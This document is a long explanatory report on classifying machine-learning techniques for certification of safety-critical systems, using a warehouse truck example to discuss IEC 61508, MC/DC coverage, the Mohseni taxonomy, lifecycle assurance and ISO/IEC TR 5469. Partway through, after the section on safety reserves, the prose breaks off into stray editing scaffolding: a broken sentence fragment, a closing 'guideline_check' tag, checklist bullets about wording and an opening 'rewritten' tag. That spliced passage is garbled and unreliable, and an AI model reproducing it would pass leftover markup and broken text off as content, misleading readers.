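# Classifying machine-learning techniques by their safety properties for use in safety-critical systems

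## How safety-critical systems are certified, and what machine learning changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, railway signals, reactor shutdown systems and radiotherapy machines. Before such a system enters service, its makers usually have to convince a public authority or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. Over several decades, engineers have settled on ways of doing this for hardware and hand-written software.

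In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a set of data. Manufacturers want it because it can do jobs that hand-written rules can't, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. But different kinds of learned models vary a lot in what anyone can demonstrate about them, so engineers and regulators have begun to classify them. They use different criteria: the safety strategy a technique serves, how far existing standards apply, how much authority the system has, whether people can read the model, and what other equipment surrounds it.

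### One conventional safety function

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions in electrical and programmable equipment. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, explains it using the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover (IEC, 2004). When workers lift the cover to clean the blade, an interlock (a switch tied to the cover) cuts power to the motor and applies a brake.

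The blade is the hazard, the possible source of harm. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how bad it is. Before designing anything, the engineers use a hazard analysis to determine what the interlock must do and a risk assessment to determine how reliable it must be. The required reliability depends on how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to a lost hand, and how often operators lift the cover, from less than once a month to many times a day. The resulting requirement might be that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the interlock cuts the power and applies the brake so that the blade stops within one second, at safety integrity level 2.

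An integrity level grades how reliable a safety function must be and how strictly its makers must develop it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a range of risk reduction (IEC, 2022). A SIL 1 function makes the harmful event 10 to 100 times rarer, a SIL 2 function 100 to 1,000 times, and so on up to 100,000 times at SIL 4. If a hazard would otherwise kill someone about once in ten years, a SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that cars and aircraft have their own scales, ASIL A to D and DAL E to A respectively. The target for SIL 4 and DAL A is around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years of operation.

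### What a certifier relies on

Nobody can run a machine for 114,000 years to check that it is safe, so assurance (the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for its use) depends heavily on how engineers specified, built and tested the system.

Written requirements come first because careful coding can't fix a wrong or missing requirement. Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems and, according to IEC, found that the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them and in design and implementation in 15%. The exact percentages mean little with so few incidents.

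Certification also depends on traceability. An assessor should be able to start from any requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to start from any code or test and find its requirement. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* how this works under DO-178B, the airborne software standard of the time (its successor is DO-178C). Testers write tests from the requirements, never from the code, because a tester who works from the code will tend to treat whatever it does as correct and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

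Requirements-based tests can still miss code that no requirement calls for. To find such code, engineers measure coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. Code that did not run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. DO-178B requires more thorough coverage at stricter levels. Tests for level C software must run every statement. Level B tests must also produce every outcome of every decision, and level A tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the decision by itself.

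NASA's *SWE-219*, which requires 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for all safety-critical components, gives the example of software that applies an emergency brake if a sensor reading exceeds a threshold and the override switch is off. Three tests are enough to show that each condition affects the outcome on its own. In the first, both conditions are true and the brake is applied. In the second, only the reading changes, falling below the threshold, and the brake is not applied. In the third, the reading is high again but the override is on, and the brake is not applied. A decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten inputs, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

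Hayhurst and colleagues also explain why engineers rely on coverage. The statistical quality checks that work well for physical devices do not carry over to software, and coverage is one of the few measures of completeness short of testing every possible input. This matters for machine learning because the checks available for it are mostly statistical.

Finally, engineers analyse how each part could fail and what would follow. If the switch on the blade cover sticks closed, for example, the motor keeps running with the cover open, so the design may need a second switch. A worn contact is a random hardware failure, and redundancy helps against it. A mistake in the specification or the software is a systematic failure, which happens again whenever the same conditions recur. Learned models fail in this second way. A frozen neural network normally gives the same output for the same image, so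 every vehicle in the fleet would make the same mistake, and running a second copy of the network would not prevent it.

The makers assemble all this into a documented argument, often called a safety case. Certification is the formal acceptance of that evidence by an authority or an independent assessor. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists eight steps, starting with hazard analysis and ending with certification. The report notes that only some sectors and jurisdictions require certification, but evidence of compliance is necessary everywhere.

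### The main kinds of machine learning

Most methods learn in one of three ways. In supervised learning, the algorithm receives examples with the correct labels, such as images marked "pedestrian", and fits a model that maps inputs to labels. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and finds structure in the data, such as clusters or the normal range of a set of readings, which makes it useful for spotting anomalies. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually improves its policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action.

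The resulting model can take several forms:

- A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and ends in an answer, so each path through it reads as an if-then rule.
- A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the answers of many trees. It often predicts better than one tree and is much harder to read.
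- A support vector machine separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training examples.
- A Gaussian process predicts a value together with an uncertainty, which typically grows as the input moves away from the training data.
- A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a simple non-linear function to it. A deep network has many layers and may have millions or billions of weights.

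A technique family is a group of methods that share a model form or a way of learning. Families can overlap because, for example, reinforcement learning often produces a neural network.

### A truck with three learned components

For example, a driverless truck might carry pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. A small decision tree estimates the truck's braking distance from the weight of the load and readings of the floor. A deep neural network detects people in the camera images. A route planner trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator chooses a path between the shelves. When the network detects a person ahead, ordinary code compares the distance to that person with the tree's estimate and applies the brake in time.

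Real trucks of this kind already have a standard, ISO 3691-4. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers powered trucks that operate automatically, but excludes public roads and other public areas. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition, explains the main requirement, that the truck must stop before any rigid part of the truck or its load touches a stationary person in its path. Both the person detection and the brake control must reach performance level d, on the scale that machinery makers use in place of SILs. The truck may travel at its rated speed when it has more than 500 mm of clearance around it and person detection is active. The limit falls to 0.3 metres per second when detection is muted. Rules like these help define the truck's operational design domain, the stated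 conditions in which it is meant to work.

The standard also specifies physical test objects that stand in for a person during testing. *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), a draft of the next edition from the German standards institute DIN, has diagrams showing where to place them for a truck that drives straight, takes a curve or pivots. These tests work well for a laser scanner, which registers anything solid in its field. They are much weaker evidence for a neural network that processes camera images, because it may reliably detect the test object and still miss someone kneeling to pick up a box.

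### Five gaps between safety engineering and machine learning

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reviews some 300 papers and sorts their techniques by safety strategy. It distinguishes safety, a property of the whole system, from dependability, a component property that the literature often confuses with it. A dependable model keeps its prediction errors low in the conditions where people use it. In the truck example, even a perfect person detector will not protect people if the tree underestimates the braking distance, and a mediocre one may do no harm in an aisle that people cannot enter.

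They then identify five places where the usual evidence runs out for a learned component. (The problem is not confined to one standard: they cite an analysis of the car industry's ISO 26262 in which about 40% of the software safety methods do not apply to machine learning.)

**Design specification.** The interlock had a two-line specification before anyone designed it. Nobody can specify "person" in terms of pixels, so the detector learns the class from its training images, and what it learned may differ from what its designers meant. The National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. They consider the training examples to be the specification of a learned component, but an incomplete one, because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers can instead specify the data, for example how many images to include for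 each lighting condition, or split a large task into smaller ones that are easier to describe.

**Implementation transparency.** An assessor can trace the 5 mm rule to a line of code, but no particular weight in the detector corresponds to "stop for people who are kneeling". Some tools show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Mohseni and colleagues mention one that revealed a steering network responding to lanes, road edges and parked cars, as it should. But nobody has proved such explanations complete, and designers use them more to improve their networks than to support a safety assessment. An assessor can trace the braking tree's decisions directly, as long as the tree stays small.

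**Testing and verification.** The code of a neural network is largely a loop of multiplications and additions, and a single image can run nearly all of it. Tests could therefore reach 100% code coverage and reveal almost nothing about whether the network finds people, because that depends on its weights. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. For deep networks this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Mohseni and colleagues note, however, that shallow and linear models on low-dimensional sensor data do not share the difficulties of images.

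**Performance and robustness.** A learned model nearly always makes some errors, even on its test set, and usually makes more in the field. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the 10⁻⁹ failure rate allowed for the most critical functions, and judge the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The first figure counts errors per image and the second counts failures over time, and most wrong labels hurt nobody. But the gap is still large after converting the units, because at ten images a second, a 5% error rate means 1,800 wrong answers an hour. Something other than the network's accuracy has to keep nearly all of them from becoming dangerous.

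**Run-time monitoring.** Conventional monitors follow rules that catch a crashed program or a dead sensor. These rules don't catch a network that overlooks a person, because it keeps running and returns a well-formed but wrong answer. Most classifiers attach a probability to each prediction, which could be used to slow the truck when the probability is low. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that predictions made with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time, but in deep networks they do not fully represent the uncertainty.

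### Three kinds of error

Since dependability is about prediction error, Mohseni and colleagues divide it by cause, into generalisation, distributional and adversarial error.

Generalisation error, also known as true error, is the probability that a model *h* gives the wrong answer on a fresh example from the data distribution *D*, where *x* is the input and *y* the correct label:

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\mathbb{1}_{h(x)\neq y}\right]$$

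The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average is the error rate. Nobody can compute *R(h)* directly, because nobody knows *D*. Engineers estimate it with the empirical error, the share of wrong answers on *m* test examples that the model did not see in training:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{\left|\{\, i \le m : h(x_i) \neq y_i \,\}\right|}{m}$$

The numerator is the number of test examples the model gets wrong. If the detector gets 12 of 10,000 test images wrong, its empirical error is 0.0012. This measure treats all mistakes equally, so braking for a shadow counts as much as driving into a worker. It also estimates the true error only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images the truck will meet. The formula is harder to apply to the other two components. The braking tree outputs a distance, so its engineers have to decide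 how large a shortfall counts as an error, and the route planner's output may have no single correct answer to compare with.

Distributional error is the increase in error when training data and operating data come from different distributions, which is called distribution shift. One form is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when the warehouse installs dimmer lamps. Another is label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but look the same as before. Mohseni and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model trained on summer X-rays and used in winter, when far more patients have the disease. Out-of-distribution inputs have nothing in common with the training data, like the view from a camera that a pallet has knocked towards the ceiling.

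Simple models have this problem too. An ordinary regression tree gives the same answer for every input that ends at the same leaf, so for a load twice as heavy as any in its training data, it predicts the braking distance of the heaviest training loads. That estimate is too short, and the tree gives no warning. The planner has a similar problem, which the National Academies call sim-to-real shift, because the simulator it trained in did not exactly match the warehouse.

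Adversarial error occurs when someone changes an input to fool the model without changing its meaning to a human viewer. In a well-known example, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a school bus made the AlexNet network classify it as an ostrich. Printed patches and stickers on real objects can have similar effects. Safety engineers usually leave such attacks to their security colleagues, and IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised persons. Mohseni and colleagues still include the defences in their survey, whatever the attacker's role. If a jacket's print hides its wearer from the truck's camera, that is a security matter if the print was designed to do so and a safety matter if it happens by accident.

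## Sorting techniques by the safety strategy they serve

Mohseni and colleagues sort machine-learning techniques by safety strategy, meaning a general way of reducing harm. Engineers developed these strategies for bridges, boilers and trains, and some of the strategies changed meaning when they were applied to neural networks.

### Four strategies from general engineering

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature and divided them into four strategies:

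- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. A builder who uses fireproof materials has done better than one who uses flammable materials and keeps them cool.
- Safety reserves make a system stronger than it should need to be. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load it will meet. A safety margin is a fixed addition instead of a multiple, like the minimum distance between aircraft.
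- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops doing its job. The dead man's handle on a train applies the brakes if the driver falls asleep.
- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as training, audits and posted warnings.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) instead divides safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural ones, and the *Handbook of Safety Principles*, which Möller and Hansson edited with two colleagues, groups its material into five parts.

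*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities (as at a roulette table), from uncertainty, where they don't. A safety factor protects against both. It covers unusually heavy loads and weak materials, which engineers can partly describe with statistics, as well as mistaken theories, unknown ways of failing and human error. Engineers can't describe this second group with statistics, because no calculation can correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

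Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved and should be left out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and leaving them out would then be disastrous. The owners of the *Titanic* trusted its watertight compartments and carried lifeboats for about half the people on board. The same argument applies to a neural network that scores extremely well on its test set.

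### Varshney's definition of safety

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) applied this reasoning to learned models and defined safety as reducing or minimising the risk and epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost passes some threshold, so a badly compressed video doesn't count. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that people could gain in principle but perhaps not in practice, and it can leave the probabilities unknown.

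Ordinary training deals with only part of this. It looks for the model *h* with the lowest average loss on *m* training examples:

$$\min_h \; \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

The loss *L* measures how far a prediction *h(x)* is from the correct answer *y*. If *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average over the sample is the empirical error. With enough examples from the right distribution, this average approaches the average over the whole distribution.

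Varshney identifies several gaps in this objective. It does not account for distribution shift, and the usual statistical corrections are ruled out when, as sometimes happens, the distribution the examples came from cannot be determined. Even a sample from the right distribution leaves rare regions empty. A detector trained without examples of people lying on the floor still returns an answer for one, and that answer depends on assumptions built into the type of model. The mathematics also relies on large numbers of cases, while a medical model may serve only a handful of patients, who can fare much worse than the long-run average. Finally, the loss does not reflect how badly a mistake could hurt someone.

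These gaps matter less in what Varshney calls Type B applications, such as choosing the top story on a news site, because mistakes do little harm and designers can measure average results over millions of clicks. In Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, mistakes can do serious harm and uncertainty is usually greater, so designers also need the safety strategies.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) adapt each strategy to machine learning in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. For inherently safe design, they recommend models that people can read and inputs that are causally connected to the outcome. Their example is an IBM project to predict which employees would resign. The team used decision trees in the form of rules, read them, and found that some depended on contracts requiring staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. That pattern was real in the old data but would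 not hold in future.

Safety reserves become a limit on how badly a model can do under conditions that nobody can predict:

$$\min_h \max_{\theta} \left( R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta) \right)$$

Here θ is the unknown condition, *R(h, θ)* is the model's expected loss under it, and *R\*(θ)* is the loss of the best model the designers could have chosen if they had known θ. Suppose the truck's engineers have two person detectors and don't know how often the warehouse lamps will be dim:

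| | Error in bright light | Error in dim light | Average if light is bright 95% of the time | Largest gap from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for each condition | 0.1% | 1.0% | | |
| Detector A | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.295% | 3.0 points |
| Detector B | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.36% | 0.5 points |

Ordinary training on mostly bright images favours A. The formula favours B, which is slightly less accurate in good light but avoids doing very badly in poor light. The formula can only account for conditions the engineers thought to include in θ.

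For safe fail, a model can have a reject option, so that it gives no answer when its confidence is low and a person handles the case. Classifiers usually report low confidence near the boundary between two classes. This is reasonable where training examples are plentiful, but in regions without examples the position of the boundary is a guess. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore send rare cases to manual inspection, as the IBM team did with an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data. A truck that must react in milliseconds can't wait for a person, so its only option is an automatic stop.

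Procedural safeguards include software that warns inexperienced users about mistakes in setting up training and evaluation, and open code and data that outsiders can audit.

### The taxonomy of Mohseni and colleagues

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied Varshney's mapping to self-driving cars. They considered inherently safe AI far off and concentrated on error detectors, as a form of safe fail, and robustness techniques, as a form of safety margin. The later survey of about 300 papers expands this into three strategies, nine solutions and 26 techniques. The first three columns below follow its main table, and the fourth lists the kinds of error each solution mainly addresses.

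| Strategy | Solution | Techniques | Main kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Model transparency | Visualisation tools, global explanations, local explanations | Generalisation, distributional |
| | Design specification | Model specification, environment specification | Generalisation, distributional |
| | Model verification and testing | Verification (formal or semi-formal), testing (formal or end-to-end) | All three, within the stated properties or scenarios |
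| Enhancing performance and robustness | Robust network architecture | Model capacity, model structure and operations | All three |
| | Robust training | Training regularisation, pretraining and transfer learning, adversarial training, domain generalisation | All three, depending on the technique |
| | Data sampling and augmentation | Active learning, hardness-weighted sampling, data cleansing, data augmentation | Generalisation, distributional |
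| Run-time error detection | Prediction uncertainty | Model calibration, uncertainty estimation | Generalisation, some distributional |
| | Out-of-distribution detection | Distance-based, classification-based and density-based detection | Distributional |
| | Adversarial attack detection and guard | Adversarial detection, adversarial guard | Adversarial |

Inherently safe design techniques help engineers find out what a model does before they release it. Transparency tools show what a model has learned overall (a global explanation) or what influenced one prediction (a local explanation). For example, an explanation may reveal that a detector relies on the colour of work jackets and so could fail if the company changes its uniform. A specification states what the model must do and the environments it must handle. Mohseni and colleagues cite work that turns common image distortions into 12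 properties, each requiring the model's answer to stay the same under a particular change to the image. Verification then tries to prove that the model has such properties. When a proof is not feasible, semi-formal methods search for counterexamples in simulation. Testing techniques include neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. This measure is modelled on coverage measures for ordinary code.

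The performance and robustness solutions reduce the errors themselves. Some change the network's architecture, meaning its size and structure. Others change the training. Regularisation penalises the network for giving different outputs for slightly different versions of the same image, and pretraining starts the network on a large general dataset before it learns its particular task. Adversarial training adds images altered to fool the network, while domain generalisation uses varied or randomised surroundings so that the model depends less on any one of them. Engineers can also improve the data by labelling the images that seem most informative (active learning), giving difficult images more influence (hardness-weighted sampling), correcting bad labels, or making altered copies of existing images.

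Run-time error detection is meant to catch a model's wrong answers before they lead to a system failure. It doesn't make the model more accurate. Calibration and uncertainty estimates help detect mistakes on fairly ordinary inputs, and out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs unlike the training data. An adversarial detector flags an altered image, whereas an adversarial guard tries to remove the alteration before the model answers, for instance by compressing the image.

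The table has no rows for procedural safeguards, which Mohseni and colleagues discuss separately under human-AI interaction design. They recommend such design to make users aware of a system's limits, keep their trust at a sensible level and prevent misuse. The 2019 paper suggests showing drivers how uncertain the car is about the vehicles it detects. This focus on users differs from Varshney, whose safeguards were mainly for the people who build and audit a model. In the warehouse, the truck could project its intended path onto the floor, and the company could teach staff not to test whether it stops. Hansson mentions that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and workers who have repeatedly seen the truck stop may likewise begin to step in front of it.

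### The checklist applied to the truck

Mohseni and colleagues intend the table as a checklist, and it has no scores or pass marks. Designers can use it to check which solutions they have used (coverage) and whether those solutions belong to different strategies (diversity).

Suppose the truck's engineers plan five measures for the person detector. They will start from a pretrained network, choose a larger version of it, use active learning to pick warehouse images, add copies with altered brightness and blur, and include adversarial images in the training. All five measures serve performance and robustness, so none of them would catch the mistake if the finished detector overlooked someone in a reflective apron.

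The engineers can add techniques for the empty rows. Under design specification, they can state how many images they need of people standing, kneeling and carrying boxes, and require that the detector still find a person it has detected when the light is halved. Under transparency, they can check whether the detector relies on high-visibility vests. They cannot prove that it finds every person, so under verification and testing they can search a simulated warehouse for scenes in which the truck hits someone.

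For run-time error detection, the developers can calibrate the detector's confidence and slow the truck when confidence is low. They can also use an out-of-distribution detector to stop the truck when a pallet knocks the camera out of position. They might decide against a guard against adversarial attacks because outsiders can't enter the building, but they should record that reason so that an assessor can challenge it.

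Some of these measures support each other. For example, scenes in which the simulated truck hits someone can be added to the training data. Mohseni and colleagues mention this kind of overlap as a reason to combine strategies, since it can improve performance and lower development costs.

The decision tree that predicts the truck's braking distance needs different measures. If it has 20 leaves, it can give only 20 answers, so an engineer can read them all and check that a heavier load never produces a shorter braking distance. Ordinary code can add a safety factor by multiplying the tree's answer by 1.5, and can keep the truck from moving when the load is heavier than any in the training data. Pretraining and larger network architectures don't apply to the tree, so an empty row for them doesn't count against it.

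The route planner fits the table worst, because most of the techniques assume that each input has a correct label, and a route through a warehouse usually has none. For learning agents, Mohseni and colleagues list training terms that enforce safety, simulated environments for specifying and checking goals, and randomised training conditions to narrow the gap between simulator and reality. But a fixed list of permitted aisles and a brake that overrides any route would protect people best, and neither is a machine-learning technique.

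### What a completed checklist establishes

The main argument for the taxonomy is the same as Hansson's argument for lifeboats. Nobody knows the true error rate of a deep network in the field, so a design that depends on one estimate, or on one kind of technique, has no other protection if the estimate is wrong. Using several strategies gives some protection even against failures that nobody predicted. The checklist also takes little effort to use and corrects a bias toward improving the model itself. Mohseni and colleagues describe performance and robustness as the most common strategy, and machine-learning engineers tend to try more data and more training first. The strategies also apply to very different systems. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), for instance, proposes applying safety margins when selecting a chatbot's training data and switching to a safe state, such as human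 intervention, when an anomaly occurs.

A completed checklist is weak evidence for a certifier, though, because the strategies lost part of their meaning when researchers applied them to models instead of whole systems. Möller and Hansson use "inherently safe design" to mean removing the hazard. In the warehouse, that could mean keeping people out of the aisles while the truck moves, or building a truck too light and slow to injure anyone. Mohseni and colleagues use the term for a model that is free of errors in its intended domain, or that someone can verify to be so. But even with a flawless detector, a heavy truck would still be driving among people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, makes the related criticism that AI research pays too little attention to designing hazards out of the system.

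Researchers disagree about how to classify explanation tools. Mohseni and colleagues list them under inherently safe design, but Varshney and Alemzadeh say that explaining a complex model after training cannot make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make predictions. Varshney and Alemzadeh have the better argument. An explanation may help engineers find faults during testing, but the deployed system still uses the opaque model.

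The term "safety reserve" also has a different meaning in the taxonomy. A bridge engineer can say how much more than the required load a bridge will carry. The taxonomy's second strategy, safety reserves, includes any technique that lowers error, whether or not the result exceeds the requirement. If a truck needs a detector with 0.1% error, reducing the error from 5% to 3% creates no reserve.

text's source title style, which is not needed, so none remain.
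- It is still one paragraph, uses paper titles as subjects, and avoids "the authors of".
- "That requirement" is kept because it refers to the preceding paragraph of the report.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
That requirement has to come from an analysis of the whole system, and Mohseni and colleagues state that they deal with the dependability of the model, not the safety of the system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) begins to address how good the model has to be, which a checklist cannot determine. It gives a mathematical method for turning the numerical targets from a system safety assessment into performance requirements for a model, together with the number of test examples needed. Its worked example is an aircraft emergency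 braking system that uses a deep network to recognise runway signs. The method does not yet cover robustness, and because it leaves out false positives and wrong classifications in individual images, its requirements are more lenient than they should be.

The checklist also doesn't show whether the measures are independent. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000, and its monitor fails to flag one bad image in ten. If the two fail independently, one person in 10,000 gets past both. But if the monitor shares the detector's camera and internal features, it may fail on the same images. If it flags only a fifth of the missed people, one person in 1,250 gets past both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned models in robots, warns that shared failures of sensing, modelling or timing can defeat several safeguards at once, and concludes that engineers must test safeguards both individually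 and together. Hansson's 2006 list included independent barriers as a separate strategy. The taxonomy encourages diversity, but techniques from different rows can still depend on the same weights.

Mohseni and colleagues also concede that inherently safe design remains an open problem, and an NP-hard one for high-dimensional inputs such as images. They call it trivial for ordinary code, but proving a large program free of errors is seldom easy. For a camera-based detector, a tick in those rows therefore records an attempt at inherently safe design, without guaranteeing that the detector is safe. Engineers can check every answer the braking tree can give, so the same tick is strong evidence for the tree but weak evidence for the detector. The table doesn't show this difference because it has no column for the type of model or the strength of the evidence.

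### Sorting by life-cycle phase

Other surveys sort techniques by development phase. *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) does this and also records each method's maturity and the types of machine learning it suits. Those two entries would fix part of the problem with the tree and the detector.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the lifecycle into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. For each stage, it lists the properties the outputs should have and methods that help achieve them. Data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Photographs of German road signs are not relevant to a car that will drive on British roads.

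Completeness is harder to judge, but dividing the possible inputs into three domains makes it more manageable. The operational domain contains inputs that the surroundings can produce, the failure domain contains inputs that result from faults elsewhere in the system, and the adversarial domain contains inputs that an attacker might supply. A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain and a cracked lens to the failure domain. For the truck, considering the failure domain leads engineers to collect or simulate images from damaged cameras, which they might not think to do if they only photographed the warehouse on a normal day.

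Ashmore and colleagues match 18 methods to the data stage alone, including documented collection procedures, protection against unauthorised changes, and checks on the software that records the data. An assessor would ask about all of these, but the taxonomy of Mohseni and colleagues omits most of them because it concentrates on algorithms. Ashmore and colleagues also list 11 unsolved problems with data, including how to measure whether a dataset covers the operational domain, and observe that all but one lie outside the core process of learning a model.

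A life-cycle scheme is closer to the way a certifier works, since each stage produces something to inspect, such as a dataset, a model or a set of test results. But it can hide a lack of diversity in safety strategies. The truck's original plan would have looked reasonably diverse because it had measures for both data and learning, although every measure served the same strategy. Both schemes are therefore worth using, with the stages to organise the evidence and the strategies to look for gaps in it.

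Neither one starts from the hazard. Mohseni and colleagues point to later guidance by Hawkins and others, known as AMLAS, which adds two steps for this purpose. Engineers first define the scope of the safety assurance, then derive the model's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system.

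## Sorting techniques by whether existing safety standards can handle them

Assessors work from standards, so another way to sort techniques is by how much of an existing standard still applies to them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, takes this approach and grades both an AI technology and its use in a system. Before that, most designers had only the standards for ordinary software, which hardly mention AI.

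### What the older standards cover

IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of software architecture techniques. The standard does not recommend it at SIL 2 or above. The neighbouring rows list error-detecting codes, retries after a fault and graceful degradation, which are all ways for a running program to cope with faults. The AI row therefore concerns something like a program that works out that a pressure sensor has failed and replaces its readings with an estimate, not a network that detects people.

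Many people read the row more broadly. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes it to mean that IEC 61508 recommends against AI of any kind from SIL 2 up, and describes the related standards for trains, process plants and machinery as equally rigid. It also lists the reasons for the rating, which are that AI may make it harder to show that software meets its requirements, has no built-in design faults, is simple enough to understand, behaves predictably and can be tested. Those reasons apply to a person detector too, so an assessor could fairly raise them against one, but would have to argue from the reasons rather than the row, which is about fault correction.

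ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, does not mention AI, and *Foreseeing the Impact* treats this omission as permission to use it. That permission is of little use if engineers can't apply the standard's methods to a learned model. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay and colleagues sorted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them for individual units of code, into those that work on machine learning as they stand, those that need adapting and those that don't apply. This analysis is the source of the figure of about 40% that Mohseni and colleagues cite for techniques that don't apply.

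A follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki (2018), *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, looked at two causes separately: the lack of a specification, and models that people can't read. This time they counted 83 methods. For each integrity level *a*, they calculated a weighted share of the methods that engineers could still use:

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

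*C(m)* is 1 if method *m* still works and 0 if it doesn't. *R(m, a)* is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose a level has one highly recommended method and two recommended ones, and only the first still works. The score is then 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 0.5. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
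|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people can't read the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Verification here means checking a design against the previous step, for example by inspecting it, while testing means running it. The warehouse truck's person detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but a usable method would have to work under both conditions, so the scores can't exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The braking tree has neither problem as long as it stays small.

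These scores count the methods engineers can carry out, whether or not the results are informative. A score of 0.97 for testing can include nearly all the code-coverage measures, even though engineers learn little about a neural network from them.

Salay and Czarnecki responded by proposing extra requirements, such as partial specifications and rules for datasets, instead of excluding machine learning. The car industry has since taken a similar approach. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the latter of which covers functions that are unsafe even though no part has failed. The main change to the usual development cycle is that engineers also assign safety requirements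 to the AI system itself.

### Usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 is meant for any industry. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. IEC 61508 ranks three ways of reducing risk: designing the hazard out, adding guards and protective devices, and informing users. TR 5469 covers AI only in guards and protective devices. It gives no method for designing hazards out, which is also the weak point of Mohseni and colleagues' checklist.

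The scheme has two axes. The usage level describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The examples below apply the levels to the truck:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network whose output triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions about its function | Diagnostics for the brake's sensors |
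| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that derives braking rules from test data |
| B2 | A development tool only, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Software that changes how often the brake has to act |
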